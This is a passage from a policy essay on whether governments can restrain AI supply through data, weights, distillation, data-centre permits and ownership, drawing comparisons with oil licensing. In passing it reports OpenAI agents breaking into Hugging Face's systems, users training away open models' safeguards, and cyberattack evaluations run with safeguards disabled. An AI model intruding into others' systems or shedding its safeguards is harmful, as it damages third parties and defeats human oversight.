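China also wants data to be used more. Since 2020 its leadership has classed data as a factor of production, alongside land, labour, capital and technology. A December 2022 policy separated the right to hold data from the rights to process it and to sell products based on it, and largely set aside the question of who owns it. The National Data Administration, created in 2023, promotes data trading and the release of public records. China restricts the export of data it considers important, but within the country it treats data as a resource to develop, much as Norway's Petroleum Act treats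 oil.

### Data that developers make themselves

Any control over collected text will weaken if developers can produce their own training data. They can use a model to generate synthetic data, such as worked solutions to invented problems. They also build practice environments, in which a model attempts a task, such as fixing a faulty program, and software or another model checks the result. The model learns from its successful attempts which strategies work.

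In January 2025, DeepSeek described R1-Zero, an experimental model trained on mathematics and programming problems without any human-written examples of reasoning. Its score on a difficult American mathematics competition rose from about 16 percent to 71 percent during this training. But it started from DeepSeek-V3's base model, which had already been trained on 14.8 trillion tokens of ordinary data.

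Human text therefore still seems necessary for the initial stage of training, where Stanford HAI says synthetic data is not yet replacing real data. But developers can get more from the text they have. The Allen Institute for AI's OLMo 3.1 Think 32B matches Grok 4 on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters, which Stanford HAI attributes to careful selection and cleaning of the model's data.

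Practice works best when software can check the model's answer. Judging whether a model has translated a large program into another language without breaking anything is much harder, and CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) notes that it takes a highly capable model. The paper also suggests that China's industry for making practice environments and supplying expert data is less developed, which may be one reason Chinese developers rely on American models.

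Generating and checking synthetic data takes computing power. As synthetic data becomes more important, a government that restricts text but not chips will have less effect on developers with plenty of chips.

### Stolen and published weights

A finished model is easier to copy than talent or data. Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. Stored at four bits each, they would take up 1.4 terabytes, which fits on a portable drive.

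The weights of a closed model stay on computers that the developer controls, so outsiders must steal them to get a copy. Toner (2026) warned in Senate testimony that American AI companies are vulnerable to hackers and to their own insiders. A government can require better security and prosecute thieves, but neither will retrieve a copy that has reached another country. In 2023 Meta shared the weights of its first LLaMA model with approved researchers. Within about a week somebody had posted them on a file-sharing network, and copies kept spreading after Meta asked websites to remove them.

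Publishing the weights deliberately has the same result, except that it is legal. Anyone who downloads them has a complete working model and can run it without the developer. Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, could delete a model's page but not the copies people have already downloaded. Alibaba's Qwen models alone have more than 151,000 derivatives on the site, according to Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*. Users can also train away a published model's safeguards, and a developer that later finds a dangerous ability in the model can't fix every copy.

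Woodward and Rogoyski compare open weights with encryption software, whose export the United States tried to restrict in the 1990s. Knowledge of encryption spread anyway through academic papers and free software, and the government had dropped most of the controls by 2000. In July 2026, after reports that Washington might restrict Chinese open-weight models, 179 founders and companies signed a letter arguing that Americans should keep access to them. A restriction could stop American companies from using these models openly, but the copies would still work everywhere else.

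Users can also turn to open-weight models when the company behind a closed model refuses a request. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, Hugging Face's staff asked the leading closed models to help analyse the attack, but safeguards blocked the requests. The staff instead used GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on their own servers.

### How far open models are behind

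If open models were many years behind closed ones, a government could keep the most powerful AI scarce by controlling a few closed developers. Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. This lag approximates the gap between open and closed models, because nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight and the American frontier models are closed. Epoch's direct comparison of open and closed models, published in October 2025, found an average gap of about three months.

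The Manhattan Institute reports that the UK's AI Security Institute puts the gap at four to seven months for tasks such as finding and exploiting software flaws, down from six to ten in 2025. The AI Security Institute and its American counterpart also tested Kimi K3 that July. Woodward and Rogoyski report that it completed a simulated attack on a company network once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models succeeded six or seven times. In a harder test, with 41 vulnerabilities in a widely used piece of software, K3 never gained full control of the program, while the best closed models did so about 20 times on average. The testers had switched off some of the closed models' safeguards, so ordinary customers would have found those models less capable.

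These estimates measure the time since the leaders reached the follower's present level. scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* distinguishes this from the time the follower will need to reach the leaders' present level. A government considering whether to hold back a new model needs a forecast of the second. If that were also seven months, refusing permission for a closed model would delay the public's access to similar abilities by about seven months.

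Governments with authority over the developers of the next open models can do the most about this. China could tell its companies to stop publishing them. Existing models would stay in circulation, much as existing oil fields stay in production after licensing rounds end, but new releases would no longer narrow the gap.

### Copying a model by asking it questions

Distillation, or training one model on another's answers, doesn't require the other model's weights. Companies use the method legitimately to make smaller versions of their own models, and some sell tools for it. The dispute is over developers who use false accounts to distill models without permission.

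Anthropic says that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. CNAS cites an estimate by Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI that these exchanges came to between 150 billion and 400 billion tokens. MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release.

American security agencies made similar accusations in September 2026. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) names six Chinese companies, calls distillation the core of their development strategy, and says it has made their training much faster and cheaper. According to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026), the agencies also dispute DeepSeek's well-known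 figure of $5.6 million for training a model, because it leaves out the cost of data obtained through distillation.

China's commerce ministry denied the accusations and said that the United States had "extensively distilled Chinese models", according to ITPro's *What is AI distillation?* Fudan University's *America’s “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) describes distillation as a widely accepted industry technique. This is true, but it doesn't address the claim about false accounts.

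It is hard to say how much distillation has helped Chinese developers. A proper test would train the same Chinese model with and without answers from American models, and CNAS points out that outsiders have neither the data nor the hundreds of millions of dollars this would take. Kyle Chan told a House committee that the distillation campaigns were serious but didn't fully explain Chinese developers' progress, since distillation can improve a model only so much.

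Kimi K3 shows why caution is sensible. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, has said that Moonshot distilled Anthropic's Fable model to build K3. But Fable had been publicly available for only about 18 days when K3 came out, because the June order had taken it offline for most of the time since its release. Moonshot could have used Fable for the last stage of training, but hardly for most of it.

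A government has few ways to stop distillation of a model that is on sale. Most of the rules against it are in the developers' terms of use, which are difficult to enforce in China. In April 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously approved a bill to identify and punish the practice. Developers can look for suspicious accounts, but they may be unable to see customers who use a model through a cloud company, because cloud companies promise to keep their customers' questions private.

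Keeping a model off the market stops others from querying it, so a government that delayed a release at home would also slow down foreign imitators. The seven-month gap between leader and followers is therefore a less reliable guide to what restraint would achieve, because the followers gain some of their speed by copying the leader.

### What these inputs are worth without compute

Supporters of compute controls can accept all this and still argue that a researcher, a dataset or a set of distilled answers is of little use at the frontier without a huge number of chips. Anthropic argues that a shortage of compute is what holds Chinese developers back, and that they have stayed close to American ones through distillation and gaps in export controls. It thinks closing both routes could secure an American lead of 12 to 24 months. Anthropic would benefit commercially from such a lead, so its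 forecast deserves some caution.

The argument is right about training a new frontier model from scratch. Yang Zhilin could take his knowledge to Beijing, but it would not let him do 10^27 operations on a few hundred chips. Woodward and Rogoyski reach a similar conclusion about governments with little computing power of their own. Because algorithms improve, a determined state can always build a model as good as last year's best, but by then the leaders have better ones.

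Compute isn't enough by itself, though, because a shortage of the right people can hold back a company with plenty of chips. Meta had far more chips than most of its competitors in 2025 and still had to offer enormous pay packages to recruit the people it needed to catch up. Amazon and Microsoft own more computing power than Anthropic and OpenAI, yet rely on those two companies for many of the AI models they sell.

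The argument is much weaker for models that already exist, because whoever trained them has already done most of the computing. Eighteen H100s, each with 80 gigabytes of memory, could hold Kimi K3 at four bits per parameter and would cost a little over half a million dollars. Eighteen is two more than the strict draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would let anyone keep without monitoring. Serving millions of customers would take far more chips, but a criminal group or a small state may need only one copy of the model.

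Improving an existing model by distillation is also cheap. DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token. If a developer trained it once on 400 billion tokens, the top of Lambert's range for all three companies together, the computation would be:

6 × 37 billion × 400 billion ≈ 9 × 10^22 FLOP

This is about 3 percent of the compute that went into the original model. At the speed DeepSeek reported for V3's original training, the 757 H100s that a Chinese company can rent from one foreign data centre without triggering the November rule could do this much computation in about four days. The American developer's chips would already have done the compute-intensive work of writing the answers, so a company that distills a model in effect uses the developer's computing power as well.

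A ceiling on training compute could therefore hold back new frontier models even if researchers kept moving and data kept spreading. It would do little about models that anyone can already download, which will be more capable the longer a government waits to impose the ceiling.

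## Whether land, power and building permits work like extraction licences

A large data centre needs land, electricity, water and often its own power plant, and public authorities have to approve most of these. An official can hold up a project by not approving it, so these permits are the closest thing most American governments already have to an extraction licence for AI.

### The approvals for one data centre

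In June 2024 xAI took over an empty appliance factory in Memphis, Tennessee, to build the first Colossus data centre. Several public bodies could have refused something the project needed.

| What xAI needed | Who could refuse | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| A site and building permits | City and county | The factory already had industrial zoning |
| Water | City-owned utility | The utility supplied it |
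| More than 100 megawatts (MW) from the grid | The board of the federally owned Tennessee Valley Authority | The board approved 150 MW in November 2024 |
| An air permit for gas turbines | County health department, applying federal clean air law | The department allowed 15 turbines in July 2025 |

xAI began training models there in July 2024, four months before the federal board voted and almost a year before the county issued the air permit. In the meantime it ran gas turbines on trailers, up to 35 of them at one point. The county took the view that temporary turbines needed no permit for their first 364 days, which environmental groups disputed. An oil company in Norway couldn't start pumping and get its approvals later.

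In Texas, by contrast, counties have almost no zoning authority, so outside city limits the state makes most of the important decisions. Developers of projects that need at least 75 MW from the main grid apply to the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), the non-profit grid operator, which the state's Public Utility Commission oversees. Most applicants had to put up security of $50,000 per megawatt to enter ERCOT's current study, according to Mondaq's *Recent Developments In Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026). For a 200 MW project, that comes to $10 million.

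If the data centre draws power directly from a neighbouring power plant, the commission may have to approve the arrangement. White & Case's *PUCT affirms curtailment authority over co-located data centers* explains that in the first such case, in July 2026, the commission also confirmed that it could order the data centre to cut its power use in a grid emergency, and by more than the plant's capacity. The state's environmental agency issues air permits for gas plants on the site. ERCOT then has to approve switching the data centre on.

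### Singapore and Ireland

In 2019 Singapore stopped releasing state land for data centres and blocked new data centres on land it had already leased out. The state owns most of the country's land, so it could do this as a landlord, much as Denmark stopped offering oil licences. Data centres were using about 7 percent of Singapore's electricity at the time. The pause ended in January 2022, but the government continued to ration new capacity. In 2023 it awarded a total of about 80 MW to four applicants.

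Developers built across the strait in Johor, Malaysia, where land and power were cheaper. The research firm DC Byte put Johor's data centre capacity at 10 MW in 2021 and more than 1,300 MW in 2024, counting sites that were still planned or under construction. Singapore's limits can't explain all of this growth, because much of it came after the pause, when demand for AI was rising everywhere and Chinese companies were looking for chips to rent. But Singapore's refusal didn't keep the computing power out of the region. By late 2024 Johor had also begun rejecting applications, turning down about 30 percent of them.

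Ireland limited grid connections instead of land. In November 2021 its energy regulator told grid operators to consider whether a proposed data centre was in an area short of power, and whether it could generate its own electricity or use less when supplies were tight. EirGrid, the state-owned grid operator, then said it didn't expect to offer new connections around Dublin until 2028. Some developers planned gas-fired power plants on their sites.

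Projects that already had connection contracts could go ahead. According to official Irish figures, data centres' electricity use rose by 31 percent in 2022, 20 percent in 2023 and 10 percent in 2024. In 2024 they used 22 percent of the country's metered electricity. The limits probably contributed to the slowdown, although growth rates also tend to fall as an industry gets bigger.

The regulator revised its policy in December 2025. New data centres can connect if they have enough generation or storage, on site or nearby, to meet their full demand. After a six-year transition, they must also match 80 percent of their annual use with new renewable power from Ireland. A company with enough money can meet these conditions, so the Dublin limit now mostly raises the cost of connecting rather than preventing it.

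### The Texas pause

On 3 August 2026 Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of every data centre seeking a connection to the Texas grid, and told regulators to approve no more of these connections until it was finished. In his letter, Abbott (2026) put all connection requests at about 474 gigawatts (GW), more than five times the grid's record peak demand. Data centres accounted for roughly 90 percent of that total. Much of the requested capacity is probably speculative, since a developer can file similar requests for several sites.

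ERCOT stopped giving data centres and cryptocurrency mines of 75 MW or more approval to switch on (ERCOT, 2026). Seventeen projects, with a combined planned peak demand of 6,608 MW, had finished every other step and had to wait. Withholding approval was a supply lever in the full sense, and it took effect the same day.

The pause was also narrower than Abbott's description of it as covering all new data centres. ERCOT said it had no authority over projects below 75 MW, according to KERA News' *Gov. Abbott orders TCEQ to pause environmental permits for data centers* (2026). Projects between 25 and 75 MW could therefore still connect, and in April ERCOT had counted 157 of them, with total demand of about 8,766 MW. The pause also left out about 50 counties outside ERCOT's grid and any site that supplied its own power. The law firm Gibson Dunn (2026) told clients that the directive "is not a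 moratorium on data center development". The lawyers writing in Mondaq suggested that developers in a hurry consider ways to start operating without ERCOT.

The exemption for sites with their own power lasted seven weeks. On 21 September Abbott told the state's environmental agency to stop issuing permits for data centres, including air permits for their gas plants. National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Orders TCEQ to Pause All Permit Issuance* (2026) notes that this may have surprised developers who had planned to avoid the audit by staying off the grid. Developers who already had air permits could carry on.

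The governor's order to pause data center permits did not stop all permitting at first. Two watchdog groups found 35 permitting actions in the weeks after the order, according to Baddour (2026), *Texas Continued Permitting Data Centers After Abbott's Pause, Report Finds*. The agency suspended the permits and shut down its automated filing system, so that staff had to review applications on paper, according to La Nación's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*.

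Those were construction permits. Air permits for gas plants, which take longer to get, seem to have stopped completely. Thomas (2026), in *Texas Just Started Approving Data Center Permits Again*, reports that his company, Cleanview, which checks the state's database every day, saw none for data centres for almost two months. Abbott lost his bid for re-election on 3 November. The agency resumed approvals in the middle of the month, and within days it had approved 2.9 GW of gas plants for data centres. One permit lets SpaceX install 35 mobile generators like those at Colossus.

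So the environmental pause delayed these plants by a couple of months at most, and there is no sign that it prevented any. ERCOT planned to file its audit on 10 December. By 3 December, 95 percent of the projects had answered its questions, but only six of more than 400 had agreed to let ERCOT publish their answers, according to KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026).

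### Moratorium proposals in December 2026

New York was the first US state to impose a moratorium on data centres. An executive order of 14 July placed a one-year pause on state environmental permits for data centres that can use 50 MW or more. SiliconANGLE's *New York becomes first US state to impose a data center moratorium* (2026) notes that the order exempted applications the state had already deemed complete. Developers had asked to connect nearly 12 GW of data centres to the state's grid, according to Linklaters.

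The legislature had passed its own one-year moratorium in June, by 44 votes to 16 in the Senate and 102 to 39 in the Assembly (Best Law Firms, *New York State Legislature Passes First-in-the-Nation Data Center Moratorium*). On 2 December the legislation was still on its way to the governor (Dalban, 2026, *New York Lawmakers Say the State’s Data Center Moratorium Doesn’t Go Far*).

Several other states may follow in January. Gina Hinojosa, the governor-elect of Texas, has promised a moratorium until legislators pass stricter rules. In New Mexico, governor-elect Deb Haaland has promised to pause large projects on her first day. Some legislators there called a moratorium "dead on arrival" in July. Others are now discussing one that could last 18 months, and a few want an outright ban, according to KRWG's *New Mexico lawmakers draft data center ground rules for 2027 session* (2026).

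Arizona's Democrats, who won control of the state government in November, also plan to take up a moratorium in January (Boan, *Arizona Democrats call for data center moratorium in 2027*). In Colorado, a legislator is drafting a pause on the largest sites, and KUNC's *Colorado lawmakers will try again to regulate data centers* (2026) reports that at least 18 cities and towns have passed their own moratoriums. Washington's governor, Bob Ferguson, wants tighter regulation, while environmental justice groups want construction to stop (Sundberg, *Ferguson Backs Data Center Regulations, Advocates Push Moratorium*, 2026).

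Politicians were still competing to attract data centres not long ago. Bernard (2026), in *Data Center Discontent Drives State Legislation Surge*, found that about 32 percent of the bills in his 2025 review offered or increased incentives for data centres, compared with 11 percent in the 2026 sessions.

These state and local measures are mostly about electricity bills, water and noise. In March 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a federal bill aimed at AI itself. It would stop construction of AI data centres across the country until Congress passes AI safeguards. The bill had very little chance of passing in a Republican Congress, and President Trump could veto it if the next Congress passed it.

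Even the strictest state proposals may not affect projects that are already approved. Hinojosa has said she doesn't think she can stop those, according to Energy News Beat's *Hinojosa Wants a Moratorium on New Data-Center Permits*. This gives developers a reason to get permits before new rules arrive, and Thomas describes SpaceX, OpenAI and Anthropic as racing to do so. In Arizona, officials approved 107 applications for data centre tax breaks before a three-year suspension could begin.

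### Megawatts and training runs

These permits have advantages for someone who wants to slow AI down. Unlike export rules, they apply to American developers at home. A government can use them before anyone installs a chip, and a site that needs 100 MW is hard to hide.

The permits don't measure how much computation a site can do. If cooling adds a fifth to the power figure that Sastry and colleagues use for H100s, a 49 MW site, just under New York's threshold, could run about 33,000 of these chips. At 10^15 useful operations a second each, they would do 3.3 × 10^26 operations in 116 days, which is 33 times the European Union's threshold for systemic risk.

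Power limits also constrain computing less over time. Epoch AI has estimated that leading AI chips get about 40 percent more energy-efficient each year, so an owner who replaced the chips after three years could do roughly 2.7 times as much computing with the same electricity.

A megawatt threshold also covers much computing unrelated to frontier AI. ERCOT's pause covered cryptocurrency mines and ordinary cloud storage. The audit questions in Abbott's letter concern subsidies, power, water, effects on neighbours and ownership, but not what the computers will do. New York's order might even miss some frontier training. According to Rockland County Business Journal (2026), it targets data centres that provide storage, cloud computing or content delivery to third parties, and exempts those designed for research. A company training its own models in its own building could argue that the order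 doesn't apply because the building serves no third parties and is designed for research.

None of the pauses affected data centres that were already running. The leading developers probably use less than half of the world's AI compute, so if construction stopped, they could still outbid advertisers and social media companies for more of the existing chips. A long freeze would eventually slow them, but the next few frontier models might arrive roughly on time.

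The number of authorities involved makes a single project easier to stop, because a developer needs nearly all of them to agree. In Orangetown, New York, a 15 MW expansion was too small to be covered by the state's moratorium, but the town's planning board voted unanimously to put it through a deeper environmental review, according to the Rockland County Business Journal. Having many authorities also makes the national supply harder to limit, because a developer refused in one state can apply in another. In Norway, by contrast, one national government controls every stage of approval, and a company can't move the oil field elsewhere.

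### The US government as landlord

The closest American parallel to an oil lease is the plan to lease federal land for AI data centres. In January 2025 President Biden ordered the defence and energy departments to find at least three sites each for "frontier AI data centers". His order defined these as centres that could produce a model that roughly matched or surpassed the state of the art, which cannot be determined from a site's megawatts alone. Tenants would have had to pay for construction, bring clean power, meet security standards and evaluate the national security risks of models they developed there.

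President Trump revoked that order in July 2025 and replaced it with one meant to speed up construction. The Energy Department then chose four sites, including Idaho National Laboratory and Savannah River in South Carolina. In October, the Air Force offered more than 3,000 acres on five bases.

As a landlord, the government could put almost any condition in these leases, including a ceiling on training runs and regular inspections, and a company that refused would lose nothing it already had. The law on leasing military land lets the government revoke a lease at any time, unless the official in charge decides that leaving this power out would help national defence or serve the public interest. That is more control than Norway keeps over an oil company with a licence. A developer about to spend billions of dollars would presumably insist on leaving the power out.

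The main weakness of federal land as a lever is that a data centre, unlike an oil well in the federal seabed, can be built elsewhere. A developer that dislikes the terms for a federal site in Idaho can buy private land in Texas. Strict conditions would therefore work only if federal sites offered something scarce, such as a power supply or faster approvals. State moratoriums could make developers more willing to accept those conditions by blocking construction on private sites, although a private tenant on federal land would usually still need the state's air permit.

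## Whether ownership makes governments more willing to restrain supply

A government that leases land or oil can limit what its tenants do, but it also earns money from them. Ownership might therefore make a government legally freer to restrain supply but less willing to do so.

National oil companies, which states own or control, produced half of the world's oil and gas in 2024 and hold close to 60 percent of reserves, according to the IEA, an intergovernmental energy agency. In the Middle East they produce around 85 percent. Aramco and its Iranian counterpart together produce about as much as the seven largest Western companies combined.

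Other estimates of their reserves are higher. *The Hidden Half*, a study of 33 national oil companies, puts the share at two-thirds, and the GECF, a group of gas-exporting countries, puts it at over 70 percent. States own even more of the fuel in the ground, because private companies also extract state-owned oil under licence.

Some governments could hardly function without oil income. In 2024 oil supplied about 60 percent of the Saudi government's revenue and around 90 percent of Iraq's. Norway saves its petroleum income in a fund and aims to spend about 3 percent of the fund's value each year. It could therefore lose a year of oil money without cutting pensions, but it still offers new drilling licences every year.

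A government can have the same financial interest in a fuel as an owner would, without owning it. Norway taxes petroleum profits at 78 percent, and it could tax privately owned oil just as heavily. Ownership mainly adds a habit of treating the resource as public income.

### Cutting output to raise the price

Owners do hold back oil when doing so makes them richer. People can't quickly change how they travel or heat their homes, so a small fall in supply can raise the price a lot. Suppose that every 1 percent fall in world supply raises the price by 5 percent, and that a group producing half of the world's oil cuts its output by 4 percent. World supply falls by 2 percent and the price rises by 10 percent. Compared with before, the group's revenue is:

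0.96 × 1.10 = 1.056

When the group cuts production together, it sells less oil but earns 5.6 percent more. If a country that produces 1 percent of the world's oil makes the same cut alone, the price rises by only 0.2 percent and the country loses almost 4 percent of its revenue. It would do better to keep pumping while the others cut.

OPEC+ tries to solve this problem by giving each member a quota. The group, which includes Saudi Arabia and Russia, pumps about half of the world's oil, according to Millennium Post's *OPEC+ keeps 2026 oil output unchanged* (2025). In late 2025 its cuts still came to about 3.24 million barrels a day, or 3 percent of world demand.

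OPEC+ has since relaxed its cuts. Eight members had been withholding an extra 2.2 million barrels a day since early 2024, and they reversed that cut by September 2025, a year ahead of schedule, according to Caspian Post's *OPEC+ Exceeds November Oil Output Target by 23,000 bpd*. They then reversed another cut of 1.65 million barrels a day, finishing in September 2026. A third cut, of about 2 million barrels a day across most of the membership, runs until the end of 2026. According to Oil & Gas Journal's *Substantial oil surplus expected to persist through 2026*, the group changed policy in 2025 because cuts had become less effective at holding prices up, so it put more weight on market share.

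For December 2026, the seven countries that now make the monthly decisions have quotas totalling 31 million barrels a day. Saudi Arabia's is the largest, at 10.478 million, according to Arab News' *OPEC+ holds December oil output targets unchanged* (2026). The seven countries' quotas totalled 29.9 million at the start of the year, based on the figures in Rigzone's *OPEC+ Reaffirms Decision to Pause Production Hikes* (2025).

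It is hard to tell how much oil the quotas hold back. In November 2025 OPEC+ exceeded its target by only 23,000 barrels a day, but some members were still promising later cuts to make up for breaking their quotas since January 2024, and others couldn't produce as much as they were allowed. Between April and August 2025 the collective quotas rose by 1.92 million barrels a day, but Argus estimates that output rose by only 1.35 million. According to Mint's *OPEC+ keeps December oil output unchanged* (2026), most of the seven were well below their quotas in late 2026 because the Iran war had disrupted exports, so that shortfall was not a result of restraint.

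Members can also leave. The United Arab Emirates, which had fought for a higher quota in 2021, left on 1 May 2026, according to Fakti.bg's *OPEC+ freezes oil production quotas in December* (2026). Those that stay have a reason to build more capacity, because OPEC+ will base its 2027 quotas on how much each country could produce. Ministers approved the capacity assessments on 29 November but put off the quotas until June, according to Libnanews' *OPEC+: the alliance approves the calculation basis, not the new quotas* (2026).

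OPEC+ is good evidence that state owners can restrain supply together for years at a time. But its members cut output to get a better price for their oil and intend to sell the rest later, so the cuts are poor evidence that state owners would give up a resource for good.

### Ecuador's offer to leave oil in the ground

In 2007 President Rafael Correa said Ecuador would never drill three oil fields in Yasuní National Park, in the Amazon, if other countries paid it $3.6 billion. This was half of what Ecuador expected to earn from the fields, which held roughly 850 million barrels. The three fields, Ishpingo, Tambococha and Tiputini, form Block 43, also known as ITT.

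The UN Development Programme ran a fund for the payments, and Ecuador promised to refund donors if it ever drilled. Few governments were convinced, and the development minister of Germany, an early supporter, objected to paying a country for leaving oil alone. By August 2013 the fund had received about $13 million, less than 0.4 percent of the target, and Correa abandoned the plan. That year the National Assembly declared drilling in the block in the national interest, which overrode the ban on extraction in national parks. Production began in 2016.

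The campaign group Yasunidos spent a decade trying to get a public vote and collected 757,000 signatures, according to Primicias' *Ecuador hizo en 2023 una inédita consulta contra la extracción* (2023). On 20 August 2023, 58.95 percent of voters chose to keep the oil underground. The Constitutional Court gave the government one year to close the oil block, which had reached a peak of 58,000 barrels a day that year, about 11 percent of Ecuador's production.

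The government had opposed closure and left the job to the next president, Daniel Noboa. He said he would respect the result, but within months of taking office he suggested postponing closure because the state needed money to fight criminal gangs, according to BNamericas' *Ecuador's president could postpone decision to close ITT oil block*. Petroecuador, the national oil company, estimated that dismantling the block would cost at least $1.8 billion, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Desmontar el bloque 43 podría costar al menos 1800 millones de dólares* (2023).

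At the one-year deadline, the government presented a plan to finish closing the wells in December 2029. It would close ten in 2024 and 48 in each following year, according to Primicias' *Exclusiva* (2024). In March 2025 the Inter-American Court of Human Rights ordered Ecuador to stop production immediately to protect the Tagaeri and Taromenane, two Indigenous peoples who live in isolation nearby. The block still produced an average of 1.2 million barrels a month throughout 2025, according to Human Rights Watch's *Ecuador* (2026).

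| Date | Barrels a day from Block 43 | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 peak | 58,000 | Primicias |
| 25 August 2024 | 54,124 | Primicias |
| January to April 2026 | 43,000 | Richani |
| 5 September 2026 | 39,852 | Infobae |

Output in early 2026 was only 3.6 percent lower than a year earlier (Richani 2026, *Petroecuador Oil & Gas Production Reaches 370,000 BOED in June*). By September it was 31 percent below the peak, but depletion may explain most of this. In December 2023, before it switched off any wells, Petroecuador had expected output to fall to 41,000 barrels a day by the following August.

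An accident then showed how quickly production could stop. On 6 September 2026 a faulty fuse triggered an emergency system that closed 161 wells, and the block's output fell to 14,959 barrels a day, according to Infobae's *Una falla en un fusible paralizó 161 pozos* (2026). Petroecuador then began reopening the wells. Sealing a well permanently takes much longer than shutting its valves, so the government needs time to dismantle the block, but it doesn't need to keep pumping while it does so.

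Ecuador's government owns the oil in one Amazon block and the company that extracts it. Voters and two courts have told it to stop drilling there, but three years after the vote the block still produces about 40,000 barrels a day. The government has also announced new licensing rounds for drilling elsewhere in the Amazon, which seven Indigenous nations oppose, according to ABC Color's *Indígenas presentan documental contra la expansión petrolera en la Amazonía de Ecuador* (2026).

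Ownership is only partly to blame for this. Ecuador is short of money and would have wanted the taxes from a private company too. But the government could have enforced the court orders against a private company, whereas in Block 43 it has to enforce them against itself.

### New Zealand's ban and America's compulsory sales

New Zealand, which is richer than Ecuador and depends much less on oil, found it easy to restrict exploration. The state has owned the country's petroleum since 1937. In April 2018 the prime minister, Jacinda Ardern, announced that the government would grant no new permits for offshore exploration, and that November parliament passed a law limiting new permits to onshore areas of the Taranaki region. Companies kept their existing permits, so the government paid no compensation.

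The ban lasted less than seven years. A new government repealed it on 31 July 2025, by 68 votes to 54, and set aside NZ$200 million to invest in new gas fields alongside private companies. Gas production had fallen sharply, and in the winter of 2024 electricity prices rose so high that some factories closed. Supporters of repeal blamed the ban. It can't have caused much of the shortage directly, because existing permits were still valid and a new field usually takes many years to develop. But it may have discouraged companies from investing in the fields they already had.

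New Zealand's ban on exploring new offshore areas shows that when a government that owns the oil can easily refuse to let companies look for it, a later government can just as easily let them. The ban still had some lasting effect, since companies didn't explore new offshore areas for seven years. Keeping the oil underground forever would require every future government to agree.

The United States has gone further and taken away much of the executive's power to withhold leases. President Biden's administration had planned only three offshore oil lease sales for 2024 to 2029, the fewest ever. The One Big Beautiful Bill Act, which President Trump signed on 4 July 2025, requires at least 30 sales in the Gulf by 2040 and six in Alaska's Cook Inlet by 2032. It also requires sales in the Arctic National Wildlife Refuge and regular lease sales on federal land in nine states.

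The act also lowered the royalty on new onshore leases from 16.67 to 12.5 percent and allowed the same rate offshore. A government that cared only about its own income would probably not have cut the rate by a quarter. Congress wanted more drilling to create jobs and make energy cheaper, as well as to raise revenue. A government can therefore want output even when it isn't trying to maximise its own income.

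Congress can't make companies bid in the lease sales it requires. A compulsory sale in the Arctic refuge in January 2025 attracted no bids. The first Gulf sale under the new act, in December 2025, brought in about $300 million, but companies bid on only around 1 percent of the 80 million acres on offer.

### Owners that can afford to stop

Some democratic governments with other sources of income have stopped licensing. Denmark and France did so by law, as did Ireland and Spain in 2021. They lost some potential revenue and faced little public anger.

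But most of these governments had little to lose. France produced only about 1 percent of the oil it used, Ireland had never found a large oil field, and Denmark's last licensing round had a single applicant. Their decisions fit both the theory that governments refuse when they have little to lose and the theory that income discourages restraint.

Colombia is a more interesting case because oil and coal are among its main exports. President Gustavo Petro stopped signing new exploration contracts after he took office in August 2022, but he didn't change the law, so a successor could resume signing them. Closing Groningen is even harder to explain by money alone because it cost the Dutch treasury so much, though it took years of earthquakes to prompt the decision.

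Owners who earn income from a resource may still restrain its supply, but the income seems to make them wait until people have suffered more visible harm. This is worrying for AI, because many people who want restraint want it before any serious harm occurs.

### The government's share of chip sales to China

AI's closest equivalent to an oil royalty is the US government's claim on revenue from chip sales to China. In April 2025 the government began requiring Nvidia to have a licence to sell China the H20, a chip designed to comply with earlier export limits, and sales stopped. In July Nvidia said that officials had promised to grant licences. In August Nvidia and its competitor AMD agreed to give the government 15 percent of their revenue from Chinese sales of the H20 and AMD's similar MI308. President Trump said he had first asked for 20 percent.

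In December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200, a much more powerful chip, and raised the government's share to 25 percent. The government also changed the legal form of its share, because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports and the 2018 export control act forbids charging a fee for a licence application. In January 2026 it imposed a 25 percent tariff on certain advanced chips entering the United States. Chips made in Taiwan and bound for China have to stop in the United States for testing, so the tariff would apply to them, while chips for American data centres are exempt.

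At first there was little revenue to share. Nvidia sold about $50 million of H20s in the quarter that ended in October 2025. In February 2026 it said the U.S. government had approved small quantities of H200s for Chinese customers, but it had not yet earned anything from them. AMD reported about $390 million of MI308 sales to China for the last quarter of 2025. Fifteen percent of the H20 and MI308 sales would be about $66 million, assuming the U.S. government collected it. Sales were low partly because the Chinese government discouraged companies from buying American chips.

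The record doesn't show that the money changed the policy. Officials promised the H20 licences about a month before the revenue deal became public, and the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, linked them to trade talks over rare-earth metals. The H200 decision is more suggestive, since the government both allowed a better chip and took a larger share. But Trump could have had other reasons for it, including helping American manufacturers. The November 2026 rule on remote access to chips doesn't help answer the question, because the rentals it restricted, by Chinese companies in places such as Malaysia, earned the US government nothing.

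Even large chip sales to China would add little to federal revenue. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has put the Chinese market for AI chips at about $50 billion a year. A quarter of that is $12.5 billion, or roughly 0.24 percent of the $5.2 trillion the federal government collected in the 2025 fiscal year. Oil's share of Saudi government revenue is about 250 times as large. The US government could easily give up so small a sum, though individual officials may still want to announce the revenue.

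The money also rewards the government for chip exports rather than for training larger models at home, so if it has any effect, it would weaken the export controls first.

### What shares in AI companies might do

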